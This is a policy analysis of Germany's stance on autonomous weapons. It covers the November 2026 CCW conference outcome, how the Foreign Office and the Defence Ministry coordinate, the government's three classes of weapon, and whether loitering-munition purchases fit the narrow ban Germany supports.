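The Seventh Review Conference was scheduled for 16 to 20 November but ended shortly before five in the morning on 21 November. Løvold reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, but that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. According to Bot Mutiny, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish the negotiations within a year.

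Løvold describes how the proposal was then scaled back. By Thursday evening its main parts were all in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", then a protocol again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption that it would be a protocol. At about two in the morning the text on the screen was a mandate to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions, and both were gone by half past three.

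Members kept the two-year mandate to "elaborate" an instrument but did not decide whether the instrument will be binding or what it should contain. For Germany, losing the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which summarized the two-tier approach, matters at least as much as losing the verb that most reports focused on. German diplomats can still argue for that approach in the coming talks, but they cannot cite the mandate in support.

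The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had presided over the talks, called the outcome a significant step forward, while Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

### Does Germany want a binding treaty?

Germany's own documents leave the legal form open. The clearest evidence is WP.13, in which Germany committed itself to a prohibition, to regulation and to the CCW as the forum, but did not mention a protocol, a treaty or binding law. The 2025 joint statement and the German speeches of September 2026 also leave it open.

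The best evidence that Germany backs a treaty dates from 22 October 2026. That day, 50 states led by Ireland, including Germany and France, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). They proposed that an expert group negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. A CCW protocol binds the states that accept it, so the proposal went well beyond WP.13.

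A month later, however, The Guardian listed Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that resisted a new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the conference. The same article also reported that European and NATO states had expressed support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to accept one, which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. Delegates worked on the mandate behind closed doors, so there is no public transcript to settle the matter.

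The October call deserves more weight because it was a specific proposal with named supporters, whereas the November report describes six governments with different records in a single sentence. Both could still be partly true. France told the preparatory meeting that it could support a mandate to negotiate but would work towards any mandate that all members accepted. Germany may have followed the same course, asking for a protocol in October and accepting something weaker once Russia and the United States refused. At the same meeting, Switzerland said more explicitly that its objective remained a legally binding instrument, though it would consider combining binding and non-binding parts. Germany has published no comparable statement.

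## How do the Foreign Office and the Defence Ministry reach one position?

The two ministries settle Germany's position by consulting each other at working level, and neither can overrule the other. The government briefly described this arrangement in its answer to 18 questions from the AfD, *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (document 21/5169, 1 April 2026). Both ministries represent Germany in the CCW expert group, in NATO and at REAIM, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The rank of the people they send depends on the meeting. When the AfD asked how the ministries keep their policies coherent, the government cited "a close working relationship" between the responsible units, which it did not name.

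The Defence Ministry sent this answer on the government's behalf. The Chancellery forwards parliamentary questions to the ministry that leads on the subject, and most of these questions were about AI and drones in the armed forces. The Foreign Office leads on the Geneva talks, but the Defence Ministry explained to parliament how those talks relate to military AI and drones.

### How the ministries consult each other

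All federal ministries follow the same rules of procedure, the BMI's *Gemeinsame Geschäftsordnung der Bundesministerien* (the BMI is the Interior Ministry). Ministries must cooperate on any matter that touches more than one of them, so that the government's statements are consistent. For a German paper on autonomous weapons, this works roughly as follows:

1. The Foreign Office division in charge writes a draft and involves the Defence Ministry in good time.
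2. The Defence Ministry comments. On important matters it also co-signs (Mitzeichnung), and so takes responsibility for the parts that concern its own work.
3. As long as the two disagree, the Foreign Office may not take a generally binding decision that needs the Defence Ministry's consent.
4. If officials cannot agree, the ministers try in person. If they also fail, the cabinet receives a written submission with both proposed solutions and the opinion of any government commissioner involved.

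A dispute over one phrase in a working paper will rarely reach the cabinet. The third step matters more from day to day because it lets the Defence Ministry delay wording it dislikes. The Foreign Office also has some leverage, because other ministries need its express consent before they negotiate a treaty with other states.

This mutual dependence may help explain why Germany has asked for such a narrow ban in Geneva. The Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, would lose little or nothing under it, so both ministries can easily agree to it.

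In 2023 the officials also had little guidance from above. Dahlmann (2023), in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, told a Bundestag subcommittee that the national guidelines consisted essentially of two sentences in the coalition agreement. The United States had issued a directive on autonomous functions in weapons in 2012 and updated it in 2023, and a French ethics commission had published a long report. Dahlmann didn't necessarily agree with these documents, but parliament and the public could respond to them.

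The Defence Ministry's side of the consultation is harder to describe than the Foreign Office's, because the government did not say which of the ministry's units handles arms control. The 2019 delegation list included an official from one of the ministry's legal divisions, and the 2026 answer mentions a chief AI officer.

### The National Security Council

A larger dispute could go to the National Security Council, a cabinet committee that the Chancellor chairs and whose members include the foreign and defence ministers. The cabinet created it on 27 August 2025 and dissolved its predecessor, the Federal Security Council, effective 1 January 2026, according to the Bundesregierung's *Einsetzung des Kabinettausschusses Nationaler Sicherheitsrat und Geschäftsordnung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrates* (2025). A committee of state secretaries discusses the council's business in advance, so the two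 ministries would probably argue there first.

The Commissioner for Disarmament and Arms Control no longer has a right to attend the council's meetings. The Bundesregierung's *Geschäftsordnung des Bundessicherheitsrates* (2015) gave the Commissioner that right in the old council, though not membership, and expressly included disarmament and arms control in the council's remit. The new rules do not mention the Commissioner, and the only arms control they mention is arms export control. They reserve places for the Inspector General, the Bundeswehr's highest-ranking officer, and for the heads of the intelligence services and two federal police authorities. The Commissioner can now attend only if the Chancellor admits them as an expert, either for one meeting or permanently.

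The seat had probably lost much of its value by then. According to a Bundestag history of the old council, it concentrated on disarmament and arms control in the 1980s and mainly on arms exports from the 1990s. The new council has a wider remit, including strategy and foresight, so an arms control representative would have been more useful there. The foreign minister can speak for arms control, but has many other interests to defend.

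There is no public evidence that the new National Security Council or its predecessor ever settled a dispute over autonomous weapons, and there may never be any. Table.Media's *National Security Council will meet in secret like its predecessor body* (2025) reported an announcement by government spokesperson Stefan Kornelius that the new council would deliberate and decide in secret.

### Exchanges of staff

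Diplomats also work inside the defence establishment. Defence Minister Boris Pistorius has had a diplomat, Jasper Wieck, as his political adviser, and another diplomat, Martin Schäfer, was to succeed Wieck. Schäfer had been Germany's ambassador to the EU's Political and Security Committee, according to osna.fm's *Defense Minister Pistorius Taps Former Foreign Ministry Speaker Martin Schäfer*, which relies on a report in Der Tagesspiegel. Von Wittke also spent a year in the defence establishment, at the Bundeswehr's joint operations command.

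The council's staff in the Chancellery also brings the two professions together, because ministries send both civilian officials and military officers there as liaisons. Pernhorst, who heads one of its three divisions, came from the Foreign Office and had led a division for defence issues there (Table.Media's *Diplomat Pernhorst to head the Integrated Situational Awareness Division* (2025)). Ingo Korzetz, an officer, heads another (Table.Media's *Defense officer Ingo Korzetz to head office* (2025)).

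Such postings help with arms control because a diplomat who has worked in a military headquarters has a good idea which wording a commander would refuse. They do not show whether officers serve in the Foreign Office's arms control divisions or permanently in the Geneva delegation, where they would be closest to the drafting.

### Three classes of weapon

In reply to the question about coherence, the government divided weapons into three classes:

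- weapons with automated functions;
- weapons with autonomous functions under human control;
- fully autonomous weapons beyond human control.

Germany rejects the third class and wants it banned internationally. It wants international rules for the second class and asks for nothing on the first. The second and third classes correspond to the two-tier approach that Germany supports in Geneva.

The government did not define the classes, and the borders between them are difficult to draw. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), a technology assessment for parliament, a system's class depends on the technology, how complex the surroundings are, and how well the operator and the machine work together. A drone that reliably recognises tanks in an open desert may be much less predictable in a town full of lorries.

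It is also unclear which weapons belong to the third class. In 2017 the government wanted to outlaw autonomous weapons worldwide, whereas the 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are "completely" outside human control. In a 2022 Deutscher Bundestag paper, members of parliament objected that "completely" left a great deal of room for interpretation. The 2026 answer omits the word but still describes the weapons as fully autonomous, so it too leaves unclear how much control people must lose before the ban applies.

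### The loitering munition

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead. It circles over an area until it finds or receives a target, then dives into it and explodes. In the preface to its questions, the AfD referred to a recently announced German purchase of such munitions and named Helsing and Stark Defence as examples of firms whose AI the Bundeswehr was testing or might use.

Helsing advertises that its HX-2 drone can attack targets without a continuous data link, according to the Friedensgutachten's *Risiken und Chancen neuer Technologien* (2026), a chapter by researchers at two German peace research institutes. The government did not assign any weapon to a class, but its categories can be applied to three ways of using one munition:

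| How the munition works | Likely class |
|---|---|
| An operator picks the target on a screen, and the munition flies to it | Automated functions |
| People set the area, the time limit and the type of target, and the munition finds and attacks one by itself | Autonomous functions under human control |
| The munition searches without such limits, and nobody can foresee what it will attack | Fully autonomous, beyond human control |

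The most important case is the second row, where the munition is already an autonomous weapon in the usual sense because it selects and attacks a target without further human action. Germany could still buy it under its own scheme, as long as people set the limits and understand the system. Even losing the data link would not necessarily make it fully autonomous, because the 2022 proposal makes an exception for weapons that people cannot technically switch off.

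New software could move the munition from one row to the next without any visible change to the drone, and so could a commander who let it search a larger area for longer. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Lena Rohrbach reports in *Maschine am Abzug* that delegates in Geneva weakened or deleted text on when an autonomous weapon needs a new check, for instance after a software update. This gap matters in practice because armies will update such weapons often.

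The Defence Ministry makes most of the decisions that set the class, because it buys the munition and is responsible for the troops who use it. The Bundesregierung says its contracts with suppliers also let it influence how they train the AI. The Bundestag's mandate sets the framework for each armed deployment abroad. The Foreign Office has a say in Germany's international position and in exports, but the answer does not give it one in the design of weapons for the Bundeswehr.

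Manufacturers also have influence. In 2023 Dahlmann found that Germany largely let them decide whether and how to build a human role into weapons with autonomous functions. The government's reference to contracts suggests that this may have changed, but the government gave no examples. When the AfD asked whether the Bundeswehr requires firms such as Helsing and Rheinmetall to disclose their source code, the government replied only that it makes provision for key technologies in its contracts.

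### The Defence Ministry's own rules

The Defence Ministry now has a 46-page AI concept, plus annexes, that covers the testing and use of AI throughout its area of responsibility, including the Bundeswehr. The concept contains requirements for lawful and responsible use and a roadmap for further work. The ministry has also created the post of chief AI officer, which the government mentioned when the AfD asked whether Germany had, or planned, anything like AMIAD, the French defence ministry's AI agency. The government did not describe the officer's staff or powers, so it is hard to judge how the post compares with an agency.

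It is also unclear how much of the concept is in force. The government wrote in one reply that rules for responsible AI use were already established. It wrote in another that guidelines for weighing the risks of using AI against those of not using it "will" follow from the concept.

Dahlmann had called for something more specific in 2023, a national concept of human control over the use of force. This could include a strategy setting out where the Bundeswehr wants autonomy and what people must still do. A general AI concept could contain a section on human control, but the government's summary doesn't mention one.

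The REAIM summits give the ministry another set of guidelines. States began holding them outside the UN in 2023, and they involve industry and civil society more than the CCW does. According to the Friedensgutachten, 61 states supported a "Blueprint for Action" with requirements for human control and reliability in 2024. Germany endorsed the "Pathways to Action" from the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

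None of this is legally binding. The AfD asked which points Germany would write into law or Bundeswehr regulations. The government replied that it takes the contents into account in all related regulations, but it did not name any regulation or point. On non-binding "best practices" for regulating autonomous weapons, it only referred to four of its answers in an earlier document, 20/11452.

### Does Germany buy what it wants to ban?

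The AfD accused the government of contradicting itself by arguing for bans in Geneva while helping NATO develop technical standards for "exactly these" autonomous systems. The party also saw a contradiction between Germany's ambition to lead on ethical standards and its wish to keep up with Russian and Chinese weapons.

*Feministische Außenpolitik in der Praxis* (Menninger and Çetin, 2024), a paper for two peace organisations, presented feminist foreign policy as a way to regulate autonomous weapons.

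The government relies mainly on the three classes to answer the AfD's charge. Germany wants to ban weapons beyond human control, and it maintains that the Bundeswehr always uses AI within the law and its rules of engagement. The government added that NATO's principles for responsible AI keep technical possibilities in line with legal and ethical requirements.

There is also a serious military case for more autonomy. Enemy forces can jam the link between a drone and its operator. Ukraine steers some drones through fibre-optic cables instead, but the Friedensgutachten notes that these limit their range and flexibility. A drone that can finish an attack on its own avoids both problems. The Deutscher Bundestag assessment had already identified not needing a data link as one of two decisive advantages of autonomous weapons. The other was speed, because the weapon does not have to wait for a signal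 or a human reaction. In its 2026 answer, the government called AI-supported weapons necessary for defence, and it regards modern technology such as loitering munitions as essential to NATO's deterrence.

Both advantages come from reducing what a person does during an attack. Rohrbach sees a basic conflict between human control and the aim of turning large amounts of data into decisions as fast as possible. People also tend to trust automated systems too much, especially under time pressure. Rohrbach's example is the Israeli army's Lavender system, whose users reportedly spent only 20 seconds checking each person it had marked as a target in Gaza.

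The AfD asked the government whether defences against large drone swarms would become less effective if they had to wait for human control. The government replied that there was no such danger because the Bundeswehr follows the law. That reply addresses legality but does not explain how a person could control a fight that is too fast for people.

In June 2026, before the November conference, the peace researchers' Friedensgutachten called a legally binding ban unrealistic for that year. It reported that people still usually decide whether to attack, although the technology to hand over that decision has existed for years. It credited the international debate with some of this restraint, but warned that military emergencies, or states willing to use fully autonomous weapons, could weaken it. One of the chapter's eight recommendations to Germany is to build up the country's AI expertise, but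 none deals with autonomous weapons.

Germany can buy a loitering munition with autonomous functions and still support a ban on weapons that nobody controls, so the AfD's charge is wrong if taken literally. But the banned class is so narrow that few purchases could conflict with it. For the second class, the government has not published limits on how long or over what area a munition may search, or on whether it may select people as targets. The two ministries would have to agree on such limits before German diplomats could propose them in Geneva, and the Defence Ministry would then have to apply them to its own munitions.
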